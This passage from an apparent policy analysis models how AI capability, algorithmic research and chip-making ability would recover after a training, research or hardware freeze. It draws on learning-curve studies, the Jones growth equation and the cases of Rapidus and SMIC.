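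Later work suggests that scale matters even more than this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues credited them with a fixed twofold gain. One other paper estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are far apart, but both papers found that the gain keeps growing with compute. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. Reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on small models, which suggests but doesn't show that its gain grows too.

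If most efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs should lose effectiveness more slowly than the usual estimate of threefold yearly improvement implies. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months for models that grew along with the industry. Nearly all of the gain at constant compute came from the arrival of the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a treaty with a firm cap needs a research ban less than the MIRI draft implies.

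### Ideas that wait for chips

A method that pays off only at large scale could still be stored during a hardware freeze, if somebody found it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this in an appendix. Most models of AI progress make capability equal to A × K, where A is algorithmic efficiency and K is training compute. The appendix replaces this with

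capability = min(A, K) × K

where min(A, K) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms now help only up to the point where there is enough compute to exploit them.

Suppose A and K are both 10 when a hardware freeze begins, so capability is 100. During the freeze, researchers raise A to 100, but capability stays at 100 because K is still 10. When the freeze ends and K also rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Without the research done during the freeze, the same chips would have raised it only to 1,000. In this model, the ideas left unused during the freeze make capability ten times higher afterward, and companies realize that gain as fast as they can get new chips.

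But researchers have to find the ideas first, and the same appendix gives a good reason to doubt that they would. The industry may have found methods that suit large scale because it was scaling up. Companies that expected no more chips would have little incentive to look for such methods and no way to check that they worked. They would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. Companies could use the resulting methods at once, so the methods would raise capability during the freeze and leave few gains for when it ended.

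The Chinchilla correction supports this doubt. The 2020 advice came from one of the best-equipped labs in the world. It was wrong partly because it was extrapolated from small models, and correcting it took two years. Under a freeze, nobody could have run the larger experiments that exposed the mistake, and the bad advice might have stood until the freeze ended. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods could make small models worse while improving large ones, in which case a sensible researcher with few chips would discard those methods.

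So researchers would probably accumulate a stock of guesses during a hardware freeze, most of them wrong. The value of these guesses depends on how quickly people could sort the good ones from the bad once chips returned, which might be quite quickly, since a method with a large advantage at scale is hard to miss. Forethought imagines a world that never discovered the Transformer and argues that even a terrible implementation in 2026 might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. A late discovery can also have a larger effect. An idea that gives a threefold improvement at today's scale might give a 100-fold improvement to the first person who tries it on much larger machines.

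The number of untested ideas also depends on how much hardware a freeze leaves running. The largest training runs now use around 10^26 FLOP, so if existing data centres kept running, researchers could test anything up to about that size. Only ideas that need more compute would have to wait. A freeze that scrapped the data centres would leave researchers unable to test far more ideas, but it would also delay the use of those ideas.

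### How far compute limits research

A freeze on chips would slow research on algorithms less if researchers, human or AI, could make up for having fewer experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If firms responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions and above 1 when either can largely replace the other.

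The simplest version of the model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour easy substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so that a lab needs more compute each year to run the same number. That version gave −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. The first result implies that enough extra research labour could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, while the second implies that extra labour would add nothing.

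The data cannot settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, and the paper assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. The exact ratio would matter less if it had stayed constant, but there is no yearly data to show whether it did. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks barely changed the results, but a different way of calculating compute prices cut the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1.

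Later contributions increasingly support the view that compute limits research, but they have not proved it. A forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a calculation in which compute makes up about two-thirds of the input to research. This cuts the return on adding research labour alone to about a third of its apparent value, too low for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. The piece proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing their results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the strongest position, since its main model ties AI progress to compute alone. In that model, halving compute growth would halve the growth of AI's time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model only reduces the cut to about 45%.

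### How fast banned research would restart

A ban on research removes the effort itself, and the usual tool for working out what happens next is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves. L is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers. λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 at λ = 0.5. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. At β = 0, a constant research effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

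Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). Suppose a ban holds A exactly where it was, and research effort is L before the ban and L′ when it ends. The A term is the same both times and cancels out. Growth at the restart is therefore

r = (L′/L)^λ

times the old rate. The value of λ for AI research is uncertain, because the data mostly reveal its ratio to β and not λ itself. The table uses 0.5. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes the same figure for the effect of compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed of research.

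| Research effort at restart, relative to before the ban | Growth relative to the old rate (r) | Years to close a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.32 | Never |
| Half | 0.71 | Never |
| The same | 1 | Never |
| Double | 1.41 | 24 |
| Ten times | 3.16 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 10 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that the original trend continues at its old rate while actual efficiency grows at a constant r times that rate, so a lag of T years closes in T/(r − 1) years. The row with unchanged effort is the delay model. For algorithms, at least, anything close to the catch-up model requires a far larger research effort than the one the ban stopped.

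A β above zero lengthens the catch-up, because the restarted research slows as efficiency climbs. For the row with ten times the effort, the ten-year lag takes 4.6 years to close at β = 0, 7.5 years at 0.05 and about 24 years at 0.1. Above roughly 0.105 it never closes. These figures assume that efficiency grew threefold a year before the ban and that research effort grows as fast after the restart as it did before the ban.

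Real values are probably higher than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the return to software research, which corresponds to λ/β in this equation. The central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4. If λ is 0.5, β is between about 0.13 and 0.6, and ten times the old effort would still leave a permanent lag of between 1.6 and 8.3 years.

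This comparison is harsh, though, because it assumes the old trend would have continued. With β above zero, that would have required research effort to keep growing steeply, by a factor of tens of thousands over the decade if λ and β are about equal. Research effort might well have levelled off instead. Progress would then have slowed even without a ban, and a restarted industry with ten times the effort would catch up in 4.6 years whatever the value of β.

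The equation also gives a rough estimate for a hardware freeze in which research continues with a constant number of researchers and chips. With β = 0.5 and a starting rate of threefold a year, algorithms would become about 42 times as efficient after ten years, compared with 59,000 times if the threefold rate had lasted. By the tenth year, the annual gain would be under 20%.

### What happens to the research effort

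Funding would probably fall first. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that new technologies depend on promises of future success, and that investors and foreign governments would take even a temporary ban as a sign that the banned technology will not be the next major one. AI research is especially exposed because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the labs' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. If a ban let companies keep selling existing models, they would still have some income, but little reason to spend it on researchers who could not do research.

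Staff numbers might recover faster than Heninger expects. OpenAI's headcount has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, so more than half of its staff joined within the past year. An industry growing at that rate could go from half its old workforce to all of it in ten months. If only one researcher in a hundred remained, it would need five and a half years. But when OpenAI hired at that speed, it had experienced people to train the newcomers and vast sums to pay them, and an industry recovering from a long ban might have neither.

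Headcount also overstates how much research a rebuilt workforce could do. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few people like Radford matter more than hundreds of others, their retirement would reduce research capacity by more than the drop in headcount. Some of their knowledge is tacit, a problem familiar from nuclear weapons laboratories, so A itself could fall during a long ban.

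Research effort also depends on chips, and the type of freeze determines how many there are. According to Cunningham and colleagues, salaries have made up around a third of the cost of training models, so we can reasonably guess that researchers count for a third of research effort and compute for two-thirds. Suppose half the researchers have left but compute has grown 100-fold, as it would by 2033 under Plan A. Effort is then 0.5^(1/3) × 100^(2/3), or 17 times its old level, and r is about 4.1. If governments had instead removed 99% of the chips, effort would be under 4% of its old level and r about 0.19.

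The figure of 4.1 assumes that compute can replace the missing people. If Whitfill and Wu's second result is right, it can't, so effort is still only half what it was and r is 0.71 despite all the new chips. A government planning for the collapse of a research ban would want to know r more than almost any other number, but the published estimates leave it very uncertain.

Secret research would keep some people in practice and raise their A. In this equation, a small team progresses faster than its size suggests because it duplicates less work. With 1% of the old effort and λ = 0.5, it would progress at a tenth of the old rate, so ten years of secret work would equal one ordinary year. With half a per cent of the old effort, its algorithms would improve by about 8% a year, far below the 1.5-fold yearly gain assumed earlier for a secret project. To reach that rate, it would need unusually good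 people or a lot of help from AI. If its methods leaked when the freeze collapsed, everyone else's A would rise immediately without their doing any research.

### AI systems as surviving researchers

A trained model is a file, so unlike human researchers, who retire and forget, it will work as well after ten years as it did on the first day. Most freeze proposals would leave existing models in place. If a research ban began now, anyone with the chips to run these models would therefore have models skilled at AI research available as soon as it ended.

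Those systems already do a substantial share of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

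*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most relevant evidence for a world short of chips. It tests how well a model decides what experiments to run. On eight open-ended research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of experimental compute as the best of the 24 human experts who attempted the same problems. This advantage would matter most if experiments are the bottleneck, because choosing them better has much the same effect as having more chips.

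AI agents did less well when METR asked them to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the easy improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human effort kept producing gains. METR published this result in July, and the efficiency of the best models, as measured by *TasteVal*, has been doubling about every three months, so current agents may already get further before they stall.

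How much this surviving labour could achieve depends on the share of research tasks it can do. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that still need people limit total output. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research output is at most (1 − α)^(−2.56) times what the human researchers could manage alone. The exponent comes from a standard estimate of how far one task can substitute for another. If α is 26%, the limit is 2.2 times, so half the old researchers with unlimited AI help could do slightly more than all of them could without it. At 50% the limit is 5.9 times, and at 90% it is 366 times. Anthropic's 26% is only a rough proxy for α, because AI may lead work under supervision that it could not do alone.

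A freeze's starting date could therefore matter more than its length. A freeze that started in 2023 would have preserved models that were little use as researchers, while one that starts after AI can do nine-tenths of the research would preserve nearly everything needed to resume, even if every human researcher had to relearn the job. The surviving systems would raise r far above 1 only if they had more chips to run on than when the freeze began, because the research effort before the freeze already included them. A research freeze that let compute keep growing would provide those chips.

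They could also make r rise after the restart, if each improvement in AI speeds up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations based on the available evidence and found such a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of them, with a fixed stock of chips. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues think the industry has not reached that point. They calculate that to reach it, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make research 15% more productive, and that the recent figure is at most about 9%, though rising.

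If the acceleration became self-sustaining, the catch-up times in the table would be too long, perhaps by a wide margin. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and that need could prevent the acceleration from sustaining itself. Both calculations also assume plenty of working chips, so if the world has scrapped its data centres, neither applies until somebody rebuilds them.

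## How much chip-making ability is lost during a halt

Rebuilding those data centres would require factories (fabs) that can still make the chips and people who still know how to run the fabs. A halt in chip-making could take at least three forms. Governments could let fabs keep producing but forbid them to move to a new process node, a newer generation of manufacturing technology that gets more computation from each chip and each watt. They could shut the fabs but pay to maintain them. Or they could dismantle the fabs and the companies that equip them.

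### What each halt destroys

Fabs held at a fixed node lose the least. Their staff keep working, their suppliers keep filling orders, and the number of AI chips keeps rising. Development of the next generation of tools would suffer, however. ASML and other toolmakers could still sell spare parts and replacement machines, but nobody would buy a better machine, so the engineers who know how to develop one would move to other work. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments might hold back computing, argues that without new research, manufacturers could improve their existing processes a little but would soon reach a limit. If the freeze collapsed, fabs would already be producing chips and work on the next node would resume roughly where it had stopped, which is close to the delay model.

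Idle fabs lose more chip-making ability, even when they are maintained. A clean room needs filtered air, power and very pure water even when it produces nothing, and a caretaker crew would be much smaller than a production staff. Suppliers may be harder to preserve than fabs. Companies that make light-sensitive coatings, special gases and replacement parts would immediately lose most of their leading-edge orders, and a government that had preserved its fabs might no longer be able to buy the coatings they need.

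Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona gives some idea of how long a restart can take. Intel stopped work on it in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction, then resumed in 2017 and began making chips there in 2020. The building was an unequipped shell, so this was harder than switching existing machines back on. But Intel took more than three years even though it was one of the best chipmakers in the world and all its suppliers were in business.

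Dismantling would also destroy the means of making the tools. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until 2019. A second attempt should be quicker, because engineers would know that EUV works and might still have the drawings. But fabs could not reopen until they had machines, and ASML could not build machines until suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes its optics, had recovered. In the meantime, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, people could make chips only by hand in small quantities, so new research would have little practical use.

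### How long existing chips last

When fabs stop, the world has only the chips already made. There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last, but Meta published a record of interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Meta traced 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of these had ruined a GPU, about 9% of the GPUs would fail in a year. Technicians can clear many faults without replacing the GPU, so the true rate for new chips is probably lower, though old chips may fail faster.

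If 9% of chips failed each year, 62% would still work after five years without new production, and 39% after ten. Even with that loss, the 42-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that the Jones equation gave for a ten-year hardware freeze would leave effective compute 16 times higher than at the start. Having fewer chips would also slow the research somewhat, which would reduce this gain.

Chips might not fail at such a steady rate. Epoch AI found that AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies that about 62% of it is less than a year old. If a freeze began now, most of the world's AI chips would be of similar age, so the stock could hold up well for years and then shrink quickly. Owners could delay this by running chips less hard, taking parts from broken servers, or keeping some chips switched off in storage. A government planning to abandon the freeze would have a good reason to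 keep chips in storage.

A fixed-node halt, by contrast, lets the stock of AI chips keep growing. Suppose fabs keep making AI chips at the present rate, equal to 62% of the current stock each year, while 9% of all chips fail annually. The stock would be 3.2 times its current size after five years and 4.6 times after ten, and would level off at nearly seven times, when failures equal production. Without a freeze, 2.6-fold annual growth would have multiplied it by 119 in five years. So holding the node and the number of fabs constant would greatly slow the growth of compute, but anyone who broke the agreement would still have several times as many chips as before the halt.

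### Investment without AI customers

AI pays for much of advanced chip-making. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, now brings in more than half the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A freeze that removed AI orders would hurt even the fabs it allowed to stay open, because most of a fab's costs stay the same however few chips it makes.

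If a fab costs $20 billion and the cost is spread over five years, it has to recover $4 billion a year. At 600,000 silicon wafers a year, that is about $6,700 per wafer. If orders fall by half, it rises to about $13,300. Cutting wages would not help much, since labour is less than 10% of costs in fabs that use modern 300-millimetre wafers, according to one estimate quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*.

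The next node would be even harder to justify. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the essay cites an estimate of more than $32 billion for TSMC's "1nm" node in 2028. Rising costs have already driven most companies out. Twenty manufacturers made chips at the 130-nanometre node, but only five at 22 or 20 nanometres. A company without AI customers might reasonably wait several more years until phone and laptop sales could pay for a new generation, or might never build it.

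Phones paid for the most advanced chipmaking before AI did. Apple was the first big customer for several of TSMC's nodes, and it would presumably keep buying if a freeze left phone chips alone. The losses would then be mostly in the parts of the business that depend on AI, such as the stacked high-speed memory in an AI accelerator and the packaging that joins it to the processor. The economic damage from such a narrow freeze could therefore delay future nodes by years but do little to slow a return to the current one.

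### Measuring what factories forget

Companies that make the same thing repeatedly get better at it, which economists call learning by doing. In 1936, the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If experience counts forever, as Wright's rule assumes, then a factory that reopens after five years should be as good as on the day it closed. In a model with organisational forgetting, experience instead wears away:

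E_t = δ × E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

Here E_t is the factory's stock of experience in month t, q_(t−1) is how much it made the month before, and δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives each month. If δ is 1, nothing fades and experience is simply total past production. If δ is 0.96, a factory loses 4% of its experience a month and has to keep producing just to stay where it is. Unit cost then depends on experience:

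unit cost = k × E^(−b)

where k is a constant and b measures the speed of learning. A 20% saving per doubling gives b = 0.32.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* estimated δ from Lockheed's records of the labour used to build each of its 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours rose again, which should not happen if experience lasts forever. Demand was erratic, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The company laid off workers in slumps and had to train others when orders recovered. The model fitted the whole record well with δ at 0.96, meaning 61% of experience remained after a year.

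The experience was also partly specific to the aircraft model. When Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, only about 70% of what it had learned on the original carried over. A factory that restarts with slightly different machines or materials might therefore lose some of the experience it had kept through the halt.

Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer. At both companies, costs rose slightly around each labour strike and soon returned to normal, apparently because supervisors stayed and worked on the line. When the three economists added strikes and parts shortages to a model of production costs, these explained much of the rise that others had attributed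 to forgetting. The result for the L-1011 is less certain because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

This explanation is only partly good news for a frozen chip industry. It suggests that a core of experienced managers can preserve a lot of knowledge. But fabs also need many specialised parts and materials, and shortages would be much worse after a long freeze than during an ordinary upturn in aircraft orders. A fab that cannot get these supplies cannot operate, even if its staff have kept all their knowledge.

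Shipbuilding has produced a similar dispute. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that American yards building Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, lost about 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month. At that rate, only 3% to 14% would remain after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) rebuilt the data from original records in the National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in the kinds of ship each yard built. It found that forgetting was much slower and "may well be zero". A summary quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* puts Thompson's figure at 3% to 6% a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

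For both ships and aircraft, better data or more complete models lowered the estimates of forgetting, which is a good reason to discount the highest rates. But none of these studies covered a factory that shut completely for several years and then reopened.

For chips, there is better evidence on learning than on forgetting. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 to study the companies selling seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the same as Wright's figure for aircraft. Most of the fall came from better yield, the share of chips that work. As many as 90% of chips could be defective early in a generation's life, and with experience that share could drop below 10%.

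### Unit cost after a five-year stop

Suppose a fab with a 20% learning rate runs long enough for its experience to reach a steady level, then closes for five years. The table shows what happens under the published forgetting rates if they stay constant throughout the closure.

| Experience lost each month | Left after one year | Left after five years | Unit cost at restart, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
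| 0% (Thompson's lowest estimate for ships) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 3% (ships, lower figure attributed to Thompson) | 69% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 4% (Benkard, aircraft) | 61% | 9% | 2.2 |
| 6% (ships, higher figure attributed to Thompson) | 48% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 15% (Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower figure for ships) | 14% | Under 0.01% | 23 |
| 25% (Argote, Beckman and Epple, higher figure for ships) | 3% | Practically none | 259 |

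The last figure is absurd, because no fab would lose so much know-how that its chips cost more than the first ones it ever made. The formula produces this result because it doesn't limit how much know-how can be lost. The first four rows are more believable, and they put the cost of a chip at restart between one and about three times its cost before the halt.

At 4% a month, the fab's first new chips would cost 2.2 times as much to make as before. If the whole increase came from lower yield, a line that once produced 70 good chips out of every 100 would restart with about 32. Costs would then fall as the line relearned. If it immediately processed as many wafers as before, costs would still be 30% above the old level after a year and would take about 31 months to come within 10% of it. A real restart would be slower, since a fab rarely reaches full output at once.

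Doubling the manufacturing cost would hardly deter a government racing to build powerful AI, and Nvidia already charges several times what its chips cost to make. The shortage of working chips would matter more. A fab that got 32 good chips where it used to get 70 would need more than twice as many machines to maintain the same supply, and it could not get the extra machines quickly.

The example also combines a learning rate from memory chips with a forgetting rate from aircraft, and the two rates are hard to separate. Benkard points out that 20% learning with no forgetting might fit data from steady production as well as 25% learning with some forgetting. Lockheed's estimated learning rate was 35% to 40% once the model allowed for forgetting. At those rates, a five-year stop would raise costs to between 4.6 and 6.1 times their old level.

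### Why fabs may not forget like shipyards

According to Benkard, most learning in aircraft and ships comes from workers repeating a task. The workers take that skill with them when they leave. In chips, learning comes mainly from engineers who study the output and keep adjusting the process. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* likewise found that yields improve through deliberate work by engineers, not automatically as output grows. Many of these adjustments are machine settings, which a company can store indefinitely. If this is right, a fab should lose its production ability more slowly than a shipyard does.

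But forgotten details do more damage in chip-making than in aircraft assembly. A worker who has forgotten the best way to fit a wing panel takes longer, but the aircraft still flies. A wafer passes through thousands of steps, and a small error in one can ruin the chips several hundred steps later. Saved settings may not work on machines whose parts have aged or whose chemicals come from a new supplier. The same paper found that some knowledge is lost even in a move from a development line to a working factory, because it is specific to the place where engineers acquired it. Using identical equipment and keeping the two sites close together both helped, but a dismantled fab would have neither advantage.

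Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped with the next in only two of the seven generations, and then only slightly. Chipmakers therefore start a new learning curve every few years, with much of what they learned before no longer useful, so forgetting an old node is not fatal. The team that can take a new process from mostly broken chips to mostly good ones is more valuable than that old experience. Much of its skill has never been fully written down and is held by people who have solved such problems together. Most of the team's work is on new processes, so a fixed-node halt would leave it with very little to do. A fab could run smoothly throughout the freeze and still lose the people it needed to move forward.

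### Rapidus and China's chipmakers

Japan is now trying to rebuild such a team. Its companies dominated memory chips in the 1980s but gave up on the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, at around the 40-nanometre node. In 2022, the government backed a new company, Rapidus, to skip the generations Japan had missed and mass-produce chips at 2 nanometres.

Rapidus had a lot of help from IBM and ASML. IBM had already developed a 2-nanometre process in its research laboratories, and Tom's Hardware reports that more than 150 Rapidus engineers went to Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn it. About 80 later returned to the company's fab in Chitose, in northern Japan, to transfer the process and tune it for production. ASML supplied the EUV machines. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) reports that Rapidus began developing wafers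 with these machines in April 2025 and printed its first prototype that July, but the company's president would not disclose how many of the chips worked.

*Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the company entered 2026 with a pilot line, working prototypes and new capital. In March, Rapidus (2026) announced that it had raised ¥267.6 billion, about $1.7 billion, from the government and private companies. In April the government approved another ¥631.5 billion. *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (TrendForce, 2026) puts total state support at about ¥2.4 trillion, or $15 billion, and gives the target for mass production as the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028).

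If Rapidus meets that target, it will have gone from launch to mass production in a little over five years. That would suggest that chip-making skills lost during a halt could be rebuilt fairly quickly, and so might not hold AI back for long. But Rapidus has yet to mass-produce anything, and making a working prototype is much easier than making millions of chips at a good yield. IBM, which sold its own fabs in 2015, could not teach Rapidus much about mass production.

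Chinese companies are trying to catch up, with less foreign help. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld export licences for EUV machines since 2019. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, still reached 7 nanometres by using older deep-ultraviolet machines to print the finest layers in several passes. This method costs more and risks more defects, but one of the resulting chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. TSMC had started mass production at 7 nanometres about five years earlier.

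Going into 2026, China still had no EUV machine that could make chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

SMIC's achievement means that a country breaking out of a freeze might not have to bring back EUV. TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, at 7 nanometres with deep-ultraviolet machines, and companies trained many capable models on it. Methods have improved a great deal since. A breakaway government with enough surviving deep-ultraviolet machines might settle for chips like these and rebuild only part of the industry.

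Rapidus and SMIC, however, have both had help from an industry that never stopped. SMIC, for example, has used imported machines and hired engineers trained at TSMC. A global freeze would remove that help.

Irwin and Klenow found that a memory-chip company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country. For a company with a tenth of world output, this implies that about three-quarters of its useful experience came from rivals, because they made nine times as many chips. Companies restarting together after a freeze could still learn from each other, but they would all be making the same early mistakes. Five years therefore seems about right for a single country that shut its fabs while the rest of the world carried on, but it is a poor guide to rebuilding after a global dismantling.

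### Steps that resist hurry

Building a leading-edge fab takes two to four years. A government can order the machines during construction, but an EUV machine normally arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly takes four or five months, and assembly and installation together take seven to nine. ASML, which makes the machines, has usually shipped only a few dozen a year. A buyer could pay more to get its machines sooner, but ASML could increase total output only if each of its specialised suppliers added capacity.

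Then the fab has to raise its yield. A wafer can take three months to pass through the whole process, so engineers would get only four attempts a year if they waited for the finished result before making each change. Instead, they start new batches before the old ones finish and test short sequences of steps separately. Even so, leading-edge companies have needed one to two years to reach good yields.

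Qualification, the testing that shows whether a new process makes reliable chips, adds more time. A standard test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to reveal faults that appear only with use. A desperate government might skip qualification and accept that some chips would fail early, but it would still have to do the yield work, because without that it would have few usable chips.

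Together, these steps suggest that building a fab and getting it producing well takes three to six years while toolmakers are still in business. Rapidus fits within that range. Restarting a well-maintained idle fab avoids the construction and most of the deliveries, so one to two years seems plausible if its suppliers have survived. After dismantling, the toolmakers would have to recover before the three to six years could begin, and that recovery might take most of a decade.

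### What could shorten the recovery

A government that expected a freeze to fail could prepare most cheaply by keeping good records. In the early 1980s, IBM's plants at Burlington in Vermont and Sindelfingen in Germany regularly compared the defects in their 64K memory chips, and IBM engineers reported that a breakthrough at one site spread very quickly to the others. This suggests that measurements and instructions can convey much of the knowledge. But each plant had experienced engineers to interpret what the other sent, and after a long freeze the people reading the records might be beginners.

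Keeping the staff would probably help more. Brachet and David found that the departure of experienced people caused twice as much forgetting at ambulance companies as the fading of individual skill. If the same split applied to a fab losing 4% of its experience a month, keeping everyone would cut the loss to about 1.3% a month, and unit cost after a five-year stop would be 1.3 times its old level instead of 2.2 times. But ambulance work is very different from process engineering, and ambulance crews keep practising because they still answer calls. Engineers would need something to practise on, perhaps a small pilot line, and the people enforcing the freeze might reasonably object to one.

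*Learning by Doing* (Thompson, 2010), a review of the research, gives another reason to expect a faster recovery. When productivity keeps rising for a long time, the gains usually come from something other than passive experience, such as new equipment or deliberate research. A restarting fab could buy some of that equipment or repeat some of that research without first making millions of chips.

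Unless the freeze had removed them, AI systems could also help by searching old records, training technicians and tracing defects to their causes. Rapidus already processes wafers one at a time in its fab and feeds data from each into AI models, which it expects to speed up yield learning. It has not yet shown that this works in mass production.

The gain has a limit, because AI cannot make a wafer pass through the fab much faster. If each round of yield tuning takes three months in the fab and one month of analysis, instant analysis would cut six rounds from 24 months to 18. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that engineers need fewer rounds, and by running many experiments side by side. *TasteVal* suggests that current models are good at choosing experiments in AI research, where experiments run on a computer. In a fab, they would have to learn from physical tests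 that return results only a few times a year.

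## What happened when other halted technologies resumed

No country has had to restart chip-making after a worldwide halt, but other technologies have resumed after wars, treaties and bans stopped them, with widely varying results. Soviet weapons scientists tested at a faster pace after a three-year pause in nuclear testing than before it, while the American government needed about eight years to relearn how to make one warhead material.

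### Heninger's search for earlier overhangs

In 2023, Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from two sources: the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced, and 21 case studies from AI Impacts' research into sudden technological jumps.

He looked for graphs with a steady trend, a pause, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. When he found one, he checked that something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, explained the pause, and that an improved input, such as a better engine for a car, explained the burst. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

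The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers raised it steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. They set one more record in 1947, then made little progress until 1963. Engines improved greatly during those years because air forces wanted jets, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and by the end of 1965 the record was about 600 miles an hour, up from 394 in 1947.

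Even this was only a partial overhang. Speeds did not quite return to the pre-war trend, and another long pause followed. Record-breaking also attracted little money, since the most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. Heninger suspects that if more had been at stake, someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner and progress would have been smoother. That is plausible for cars, but it gives little reason to expect smooth progress in AI, because an enforced freeze would stop companies from using better chips however much they wanted to.

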